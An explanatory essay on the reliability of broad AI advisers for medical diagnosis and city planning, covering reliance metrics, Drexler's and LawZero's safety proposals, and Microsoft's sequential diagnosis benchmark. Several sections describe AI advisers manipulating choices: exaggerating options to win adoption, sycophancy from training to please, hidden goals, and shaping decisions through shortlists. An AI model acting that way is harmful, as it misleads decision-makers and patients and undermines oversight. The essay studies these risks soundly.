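# Can a broad-knowledge AI be relied on to support decisions in medicine, city planning and policy?

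## What a broad AI adviser is and what "reliable enough" means

A broad AI adviser is an AI system with knowledge of many fields that answers questions and proposes options but does not carry out the decision. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems provide decision support, meaning information or suggestions for a person who remains responsible for the choice.

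Suppose a doctor and a city official consult the same AI system. The doctor describes a 58-year-old woman who has had a fever for three weeks, has lost weight and has a new heart murmur, and asks what could explain it. The system returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, perhaps with an infection of the heart valves at the top. The official writes that a district of 20,000 people will probably grow to 35,000 in ten years, and asks what it will need. The system lists two primary schools, a wider sewer main, a bus line and a clinic. Neither answer affects the patient or the district until the doctor chooses a test or treatment and the council finds the money.

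### The stages of a decision

Between the question and the result lie several different jobs, and an adviser may be good at one and useless at the next.

| Stage | The doctor | The city official |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | History, examination, blood tests | Building permits, birth rates, pipe capacity |
| Listing options | Conditions that fit, tests that could separate them | School, sewer, bus line, clinic |
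| Predicting consequences | What happens if treatment starts now, or waits | Pupils in ten years, cost, risk of flooding |
| Final weighing | Whether this patient should accept the risk of surgery | Whether the school comes before the sewer |
| Acting | Prescribing, operating | Voting the budget, digging |

Final weighing is the step in which someone trades off competing considerations, such as safety, cost and fairness, and chooses one option. Unlike the earlier stages, it has no correct answer to check against. A blood culture can show that a listed diagnosis was wrong, and later enrolment can show that a forecast of pupil numbers was wrong. But two councils with identical forecasts can rank a school and a sewer differently without either having a fact wrong. This is the usual reason for leaving the step to a person, though whoever draws up the shortlist has already ruled out some options.

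### Why breadth matters

Both requests involve more than one specialty. The woman with the fever might have an infection, a cancer or an autoimmune disease, and her doctor cannot know which specialist to call until the diagnosis is partly worked out. The problem is worse in city planning. Zheng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Urban planning in the era of large language models* that planning draws on geography, economics and sociology at once, while the AI models planners used before LLMs learned from small datasets, each built for one task.

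MYCIN, an early medical adviser built at Stanford in the 1970s, chose antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, but covered no other illness. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) reported in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that the project had taken 15 person-years of work. The team wrote profiles of more than 500 diseases by hand, rating how strongly each finding pointed to the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. They estimated that the program still covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses. Of 42 published cases they considered for testing, just 19 were limited to diseases in the program.

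Cities also got large-scale models, computer simulations meant to represent much of a city's growth together. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the planning researcher Douglass Lee blamed their limited success on their heavy data requirements and on a complexity that the intended users could not follow. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) was more favorable, but it defended a narrower claim, that such modeling was useful when limited to one sector of the city.

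An LLM gets its broad knowledge from its training text, so nobody has to write a profile for each disease, and users can ask it questions in ordinary language. INTERNIST-1's builders could list the diseases their program did not cover, but nobody can make such a list for an LLM, so anyone who wants to know where it fails has to test it.

### Four parts of reliability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "The system is 90% accurate" is therefore not yet a claim about reliability. For decision support, it also helps to split reliability into four parts, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

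**Accuracy** is the share of answers that are right, which depends on what the researcher counts as right. Miller and colleagues gave INTERNIST-1 credit only when it settled on the correct disease or put it at the top of an unresolved list, so a correct disease in second place counted as a miss. A researcher who accepts the right disease anywhere in the top ten will report a much better figure for the same lists. The official's question is harder to mark because the district will not be full for a decade and no one will see what would have happened with a different plan. In such cases, researchers tend to use experts' ratings of the answer instead.

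**Consistency** means giving the same answer when a question is reworded. If one doctor writes "breathless on the stairs" and another writes "dyspnea on exertion", the list of possible diseases should be the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general assistant tasks, each also given in five paraphrases. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, and the newest were generally only modestly better. When the team ran an identical task five times, models that could solve it often failed on some runs. The software itself took actions in these tasks, so the scores do not transfer directly to advice.

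Their rewording score can also hide inconsistency, because it divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 8 of ten correctly in the original wording, and questions 3 to 10 correctly when they are paraphrased. It gets a perfect score, although four of its answers changed between right and wrong. A doctor who asks a question only once can't tell whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

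**Calibration** is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues found real improvement in the calibration of recent models. They also measured whether a model's more confident answers are more likely to be right, which is easily confused with calibration. On the general assistant tasks, this had not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. A system that gives every diagnosis 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check. Pan and colleagues add that it should count as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer or refers the question to a person.

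The fourth part is the **quality of the decision that person and system reach together**. It is the most important part for decision support because the doctor chooses the patient's treatment and the council decides what to build. An excellent list of possible diagnoses changes nothing if the doctor ignores it, while a mediocre list can help if it reminds her of a disease she had forgotten, or do harm if it leads her to abandon a correct diagnosis. Testing the system alone does not measure these effects.

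### How people go wrong with advice

Over-trust, which researchers also call overreliance, means accepting an adviser's suggestion when it is wrong. For example, a traveler is wrongly told she doesn't need a visa and books the flight. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The term describes what people do, whether or not they feel trust. Warren and colleagues note that people may also follow bad advice by mistake, or because they want someone else to be responsible.

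Over-trust means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and automation bias is the tendency that produces it. An example is a driver who follows the navigation screen past a sign saying that the bridge is closed. Under-use is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion. A cook does this when he reads correct advice to give the chicken another twenty minutes but serves it because it looks done.

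To measure these habits, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They defined two rates, both ideally 100%. The adoption rate, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR), is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the adviser's correct answer. If a teammate at a pub quiz gives you the right answer to ten questions you got wrong, and you change three, your adoption rate is 30%. The resistance rate, or relative self-reliance (RSR), is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer when the adviser gives a wrong one. If the teammate argues against ten of your correct answers and you keep seven, your resistance rate is 70%.

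Those quiz figures are close to what Schemmer and colleagues measured. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a small text classifier, and the team picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among the 100 people who saw the classifier's verdict without an explanation, the adoption rate was 29.6% and the resistance rate 71.9%. This means people gave up their answer in about 30% of the cases where the classifier rightly disagreed with them, and in about 28% of the cases where it wrongly did. The team took the resistance rate as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the figures fit better with people rarely changing their answers and barely being able to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, which is no real change.

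People show the opposite habit in other tasks. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong AI advice only about 40% of the time. So neither figure describes how people treat AI in general, and a resistance rate is hard to interpret without the adoption rate.

Both rates also leave out every case in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. Suppose the doctor has the wrong disease in mind and the system names the same one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, show that an older method counts this as overreliance if she keeps that diagnosis, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues does not count it at all. The case is still dangerous, because she now feels sure and may stop looking.

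### When is it enough?

A percentage alone can't show whether an adviser is reliable enough, because that also depends on the alternative. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. MYCIN received acceptable ratings 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty and 30% for a medical student. INTERNIST-1 did worse than the doctors it was compared with. It got 25 of 43 diagnoses right, against 28 for the clinicians at the hospital and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print, and its developers judged it not reliable enough for clinical use. The alternative matters just as much for the official, who can compare the adviser's list with the planning department's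 advice in a large city but may have only a guess to go on in a small town.

Errors also differ in how serious they are. In the meningitis cases, an unnecessary antibiotic was a fairly small mistake because doctors could stop it once the laboratory had identified the germ. Leaving tuberculosis untreated was a grave mistake. The nine human prescribers failed to cover a treatable germ seven times, and five of those failures came from a single tuberculosis case. MYCIN had no such failures. In the growing district, the city can reroute a bus line next spring, but a sewer main that is too narrow will stay in the ground for decades.

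How reliable an AI adviser must be also depends on the chance that somebody catches an error before it does damage. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works on its own. Review helps only when the reviewer can spot the mistake. A doctor can use a test to rule out a wrong diagnosis on a list, but the list gives her no reason to test for a disease it omits. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which an LLM presents as current and a technician follows, without any single component appearing to have failed.

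A gain in accuracy can be cancelled out if users catch fewer of the remaining errors. Suppose one adviser errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its user catches 6 of the errors, leaving 4 bad decisions. A newer adviser errs in only 5 cases, but its errors are so plausible that the user catches just 1, which also leaves 4 bad decisions.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theory can show under what conditions advice could improve a decision, but not whether real doctors and officials meet those conditions. Tests of the system alone measure how often its answers are right. In medicine, these tests usually replace real cases with vignettes, written descriptions in which someone has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. The results quickly become outdated. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions or the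 tools around it change.

Experiments with users can show whether people choose better with the advice than without it, and can measure how much they adopt or resist it. Their findings about human habits probably still apply after the model is replaced, but the participants are often not the people who would make these decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay participants or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI.

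Trials in working clinics test whether patients end up better off. Yu and colleagues did not answer that question for MYCIN, and Miller and colleagues wrote in 1982 that INTERNIST-1 would need such a trial, covering accuracy, cost and danger to the patient. Records of everyday use show what people ask and what they do with the reply, but usually not what they would have done without it. Tests of safeguards start from the assumption that people trust the adviser too much, and measure whether a warning, a visible source or a forced pause reduces this over-trust and whether it also makes people ignore good advice.

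## Theory: can an adviser suggest options without shaping the choice?

An AI system that only gives advice can shape decisions, because advice is meant to change what people do. It looks safer than a system that acts, since a bad suggestion does nothing until a person carries it out. But an adviser with no access to a city's budget can still change how the money is spent, by describing one project more attractively than another or by leaving a project off the list.

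### Advice that gains nothing by persuading

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that society could get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translation or engineering design, without building a single agent with broad goals of its own. Advice is one of these services, and Drexler thought its safety depended on what developers optimize it for.

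Suppose developers optimize the adviser for good outcomes. Its score then depends on both how good a plan is and how likely the client is to follow it. If a plan is worth V when carried out, the client follows it with probability q, and doing nothing is worth zero, the expected score is q × V. Say a clinic is worth 6. An honest description that persuades the council half the time has an expected score of 3, while an exaggerated one that persuades it 90% of the time has an expected score of 5.4. A project worth only 4 would score 3.6 with an equally persuasive description, which is still more than the clinic scores when described honestly.

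Drexler instead suggested scoring advice only on V, what would happen if the client followed it. Exaggerating would then gain the adviser nothing, because it raises q but doesn't change V. He also suggested that advisers offer people a set of options to choose from, with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each. The options would be judged by Pareto optimality, which rules out an option only when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Drexler expected leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, since such decisions are rarely urgent and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a less hopeful account, describing economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight.

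Drexler saw a weakness in his own scheme. If developers compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the one with the most appealing advice, whether or not the advice is good. Today's chatbots carry this risk. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers train current models to please, which leads to problems such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. So most doctors and officials cannot currently consult the kind of neutral adviser Drexler describes.

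### The Scientist AI

LawZero is a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It proposes a system, the Scientist AI, that would estimate what is true and pursue no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains it by splitting agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). The system is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

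An ordinary LLM learns to continue sentences, so it learns to reproduce what people say, including their errors and their attempts to persuade. LawZero would start by attaching each claim in the training text to its source. For example, "The clinic will cut emergency visits by a fifth" would become "the health department's report stated that the clinic will cut emergency visits by a fifth", which is true even if the forecast was wrong. LawZero would present only a small class of statements, such as direct measurements and mathematical proofs, as plain fact.

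The central component, the Predictor, then learns to explain these records. When a source makes a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself. A thousand web pages saying that the Earth is flat would mostly improve its model of the people who write such pages. The Predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data. A separate component generates hypotheses and arguments, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

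The main protection against hidden goals is what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. Developers may not reward a forecast because it led to a good outcome, or pick the version of the model whose forecasts had the best results after release. Any goal is written into the scaffold, LawZero's name for the ordinary computer code around the Predictor. The scaffold can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would be too likely to cause harm.

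Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They proved, under stated assumptions, that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favored any of them, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the limit would be one in a million. The strength of the guarantee depends on the paper's arguments that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small, because no training signal favors such answers.

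It also covers only hidden goals. The paper excludes misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For a doctor, honest mistakes matter at least as much, because a perfectly disinterested Predictor can still put the wrong disease first. There was also no finished system to test when the paper appeared. The paper lists what the rewriting of the training text must achieve but doesn't give a complete method, and Bengio described even a rough first version as still planned in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in April 2026.

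Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Suppose that if the city forecasts 35,000 people for the official's district, the council will build schools, families will move in, and the population will reach 35,000. If the city forecasts 20,000, nobody will build anything and the population will stay at 20,000. Either forecast would come true if published, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold choose by explicit rules that people can audit, while Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Whichever rule the developers adopt will help determine how large the district becomes.

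### From ranking moves to choosing them

A common objection is that a system that ranks options can easily be turned into one that chooses them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that only learns to fit its observations has none. But someone could train a classifier to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and then, without changing the classifier, add a line of code that plays the move with the highest estimate.

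When 80,000 Hours raised this criticism, Bengio agreed that asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a goal is enough to produce a policy, meaning a rule for acting. LawZero intends to build an agent this way as a later step.

The reply is that the classifier's estimates don't depend on what anyone does with them. If it gives a bishop move a 60% chance of winning, the figure is the same whether the player will follow it or ignore it. An adviser trained to make the player win could do better by overstating the 60% to a player who distrusts bishop moves, which is another case of Drexler's q × V. Keeping the goal in separate code also lets people read it, change it and put a check in front of it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025)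 describes the approach as an architectural bet that AI can become more capable by getting better at explanation and prediction, instead of by gaining open-ended agency.

I think this is the right way to see it for the model alone, and less convincing for the model together with its user.

 

An official who always builds whichever option is ranked first does the same job as the extra line of code. *From AGI to ASI* goes further and classifies any question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control than other agents. Advice therefore stays separate from choice only if the person deciding does some of the weighing herself.

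An answer can also include a plan to build an AI agent. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit public users to factual questions and bar questions about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. City planners would need a narrower ban, because predicting how many residents will ride a new bus also means predicting the behavior of agents.

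According to the same critique, a system may be unable to learn what causes what without acting. Towns with good bus lines may be richer, but the official can't infer from that what a new line would do for her district. One commenter answered that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects. The Predictor's training data would also include medical studies and repeated experiments, so it could learn from trials that people have already run. This answer is stronger for drugs, which researchers often test in trials, than for sewers and bus lines.

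### What a shortlist leaves out

Suppose an adviser has no goal, exaggerates nothing and forecasts accurately. The official can afford one of three projects, and the adviser scores each project out of 10 on cost and other criteria. A high cost score means the project is cheap. The adviser then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get a total for each project.

| Project | Safety | Access | Cost | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
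|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wall | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Clinic | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Bus line | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The flood wall ranks first if safety gets half the weight, but last if access does. If the adviser uses the access-first weights and shows only the top two options, the official sees accurate scores for the clinic and the bus line but doesn't see the flood wall. An official who puts safety first would have chosen the flood wall. Instead, she picks the clinic and believes she did the final weighing herself.

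A much smaller difference in values, about 0.07 in the weight on safety, can have the same effect. If the weight on cost stays at 0.2 and the rest shifts gradually from safety to access, the flood wall ranks first while the weight on safety is above about 0.47 and drops to third once that weight falls below 0.40.

Drexler's Pareto standard would keep all three projects, since each is the best on some criterion. The official would still see the flood wall, but her list would be no shorter. With forty projects and ten criteria, the standard might rule out very few, and she would have to cut the list herself or let the adviser apply weights. The adviser could ask for her weights first, or show which project ranks highest under several sets of weights.

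Even then, whoever assigns the scores has already done some weighing. To give an option a 9 for safety, they have to decide how much deaths, injuries and flooded homes each count. Somebody also limited the choice to a wall, a clinic and a bus line, when the city could have stopped building on the flood plain.

The Scientist AI has this problem too. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the component that generates ideas to a lower safety standard than the Predictor, reasoning that the Predictor will evaluate whatever it produces. That evaluation can catch a false claim about a flood wall, but if the generator never mentions a flood wall, the Predictor has no claim about one to evaluate.

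### Value judgments in statements of fact

Philosophers made a version of this argument long before AI advisers existed. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

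An adviser writing a differential diagnosis makes the same decision about each disease it leaves out. Suppose that listing a disease leads to a test. Listing it is worthwhile when the probability that the patient has it times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability that the patient doesn't have it times the harm of a needless test. If missing the disease is 99 times as bad as a needless test, the disease belongs on the list at any probability above 1%. If missing it is only four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%. Two advisers who agree on every probability could therefore give the doctor different lists because they weigh these harms differently.

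An adviser could try to avoid shaping the choice by reporting probabilities and leaving every cutoff to the user. In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this as the proper job of scientists, and it is close to what the Predictor would do. Rudner had already rejected the idea, arguing that to report a probability of 10% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. His argument seems hasty, since a person or a program can give an estimate without settling that it is exactly right.

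Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agreed that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of the argument concerns the form in which these scientists have to report their results. For example, if a city wants flood risks labeled low, medium or high, an adviser with a borderline estimate has to decide which way to round. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported uncertainty. A lab result with a known error rate might meet those conditions, but a forecast of a district's population in ten years probably doesn't.

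The Scientist AI also needs a threshold for the estimated risk of harm, above which its scaffold withholds an answer. Somebody has to set that threshold, which is the decision Rudner described, written into code. On openly moral questions, Bengio and colleagues would have the system record "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and they don't promise that it will converge on moral truth. Such a system might estimate how many residents want the clinic before the flood wall, but it would have no special authority on whether the clinic should come first.

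In planning, people may disagree about what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science developed to solve. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. One resident thinks the district's problem is flooding, while another thinks it is that poor families can only afford homes on low ground. These two descriptions lead to different lists of projects. Rittel and Webber also held that a policy can't be correct or false in any meaningful way, and that talk of optimal solutions makes no sense without severe qualifications. In the shortlist example, the weights are such a qualification. Once somebody sets them, one project is best, but people can still disagree about the weights.

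### How often the person and the adviser are right together

Many questions in medicine are tame compared with these because they have a right answer, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis. For such questions, simple arithmetic gives a person's accuracy with an adviser's help, provided the person answers before seeing the advice.

Every case falls into one of four groups. When both are right at first, they agree and the final answer is right. When only the adviser is right, the final answer is right if the person switches, and the adoption rate measures how often that happens. When only the person is right, the final answer is right if the person holds firm, which is the resistance rate. When both are wrong, the simple version of the calculation assumes that the final answer is wrong. This gives:

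joint accuracy = both right + (only adviser right × adoption rate) + (only person right × resistance rate)

Here is an example with an adoption rate of 0.64 and a resistance rate of 0.65.

| Who is right at first | Share of cases | Chance of a right final answer | Added to joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62% | 1 | 62.0% |
| Only the adviser | 23% | 0.64 | 14.7% |
| Only the person | 8% | 0.65 | 5.2% |
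| Neither | 7% | 0 | 0% |

The person alone is right in 70% of cases and the adviser alone in 85%. Together they are right in about 82%, so the advice helps the person a great deal, but the pair still does worse than the adviser alone. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would be right in 93%.

Advice lowers a person's accuracy when the right answers given up outnumber the wrong answers corrected, that is, when only person right × (1 − resistance rate) is greater than only adviser right × adoption rate. In the example, the person gives up right answers in 2.8% of cases and corrects wrong ones in 14.7%, so the advice helps. An adviser that is right only half the time could lower the same person's accuracy, even with both rates unchanged. If the person and adviser are both right in 45% of cases, only the adviser in 5%, only the person in 25% and neither in 25%, joint accuracy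 is about 64%, compared with 70% for the person alone. The person would need a resistance rate of at least 87% to avoid losing accuracy.

The pair beats the adviser alone only if the person corrects more of the adviser's mistakes than she adds of her own. In the first example, she corrects a mistake in 5.2% of cases by resisting wrong advice and adds one in 8.3% by rejecting right advice. With the same resistance rate, she would need an adoption rate above 77% for the pair to beat the adviser.

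A person with an adviser can be more accurate than either alone only if the person can tell good advice from bad. If the person switches to the adviser's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, as the hotel-review judges in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues nearly did, joint accuracy falls between the person's own accuracy and the adviser's. Switching more often moves it closer to the adviser's.

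The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Out of 1,000 patients in the first example, advice corrects 147 wrong diagnoses and makes 28 right ones wrong. If the corrected errors were all misdiagnosed minor rashes, at one unit of harm each, and the new errors were all missed cases of tuberculosis, at ten units each, the advice would prevent 147 units of harm and cause 280. Accuracy would rise by 12 percentage points, but patients would be worse off overall.

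The formula also leaves out answers that neither party had at first. A doctor who suspects flu reads a wrong suggestion of malaria, remembers to ask about travel, and works out that the patient has dengue fever. The formula counts that case as a failure. It also misses the opposite case, in which a doctor and an adviser start out agreeing on the right answer and a long exchange leads the doctor to abandon it. If the doctor consults the adviser before forming her own view, she has no first answer to switch from, so the two rates don't apply.

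A new model changes all four shares and may also change the two rates, so using its accuracy with the old rates in the formula gives only a rough estimate.

### When everyone asks the same model

The calculation so far covers one person with one adviser. If 100 towns each ask a different engineer how wide a sewer main should be, and each engineer independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, about 15 towns will get a bad answer, usually between 8 and 22. If all 100 ask one model with a 15% chance of being wrong, and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 15% chance that every town gets a bad answer and an 85% chance that none do. The average number of bad answers is 15 in both cases, but only the shared model is at all likely to give every town a bad answer.

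Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If three independent advisers are each right 85% of the time, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time, which removes more than half of the errors. Three people who pass on the same model's answer are still right only 85% of the time, and they may feel more confident because nobody disagreed. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may not know that the colleague typed the symptoms into the same system.

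Real advisers fall between these extremes. Engineers learn from the same textbooks and repeat some of the same mistakes, and because a model's answers are not fully consistent, its users don't all get the same errors. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for all users at once, which is faster than retraining 100 engineers. But people often find mistakes by noticing that one answer differs from the rest, and a shared error may leave no such difference. *AI Safety* recommends supplementing the Predictor with varied and partly independent controls. For the official, one such control would be an engineer who works out the pipe size without seeing the AI's answer.

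Default weights can spread in the same way. Human planners in 100 towns would probably disagree about how much safety matters compared with access, and some would put the flood wall first. If all the towns use one adviser with the access-first weights and a two-item shortlist, any town with the same three projects and scores will see only the clinic and the bus line.

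## Tests of AI diagnosis on written and simulated cases

To estimate how often a doctor and an adviser will be right together, we first need to know how often the adviser is right alone. Medical researchers have mostly measured this on written cases, and since the 1950s they have used the clinicopathological conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). These are accounts of real, difficult cases in which an expert reasons toward a diagnosis before the answer is revealed. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on cases from this series.

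Like other vignettes, these cases come with the facts already gathered. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). Microsoft's test therefore reveals most of the case only when someone asks for it.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

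In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his lung images, and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor or AI can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

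A second AI model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and answers the requests. In the 2025 version this was OpenAI's o4-mini, following rules that doctors had helped to write. It releases a finding, even one that would settle the diagnosis, only when the test-taker specifically requests it. For example, the test-taker has to order a complete blood count, rather than just "blood work", to get the numbers. The gatekeeper doesn't interpret results.

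Test-takers often requested medical tests that the real patient had never had. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available", but this revealed that the real doctors had taken a different approach. Nori and colleagues then had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

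A third model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same even if a detail is missing. Doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from human participants. They disagreed with five of the judge's scores and thought four of those were too strict.

The benchmark also tracks how much the test-taker spends. Each round of questions counts as a doctor's visit and costs $300, and most tests cost what a large American health system charged for them in 2023. If spending weren't tracked, a test-taker could order every available scan and biopsy without penalty.

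### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, is not a new language model. It is software that makes an existing LLM play a panel of five doctors:

- **Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- **Test-Chooser** proposes up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart.
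- **Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and for tests that could disprove it.
- **Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- **Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate between the roles, the model asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis. If it does not give a diagnosis, it receives the results and the next round begins.

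Nori and colleagues describe one case, picked because the panel did well on it, of a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a total cost of $3,431. With the panel, the possibility of a poison inside the hospital came up in the first round. A question about hand sanitizer then led the patient to admit drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

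In 2025, o3 with a cost-limited version of the panel was right in 79.9% of cases. For comparison, 21 generalist doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases. That result depended heavily on a rule against using search engines or any other online source. Nori and colleagues set the rule because the doctors could have found the published answers online, but a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up.

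### The results of October 2026

Microsoft published a new comparison in the journal *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. This time the doctors could use reference materials. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for the generalists. On a second set of 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%.

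Reference materials probably explain part of the doctors' improvement since 2025. The emergency cases are also closer to ordinary hospital work than the NEJM puzzles are. The gap shrinks from 47 percentage points on the puzzles to about 33 on the emergency cases, mostly because the doctors do better.

Microsoft also ran several models with only a short, simple prompt, which helps show how much of this comes from the panel. Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* report the models' scores on the NEJM cases.

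| Model | Short prompt only | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

The headline figure is for GPT-5 with the panel, which scored 47 points higher than the doctors. GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel scored 43 points higher, so the panel added four. The panel's share of the lead was larger for GPT-5.5, at about 15 of 51 points, and largest for the weak Gemini model. The panel made almost no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

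GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the newer of the two OpenAI models, but with the short prompt it scored seven points lower than GPT-5. This matters for anyone who consults a model through an ordinary chat window. A hospital that switched to GPT-5.5 without changing its instructions could have got worse advice on hard cases.

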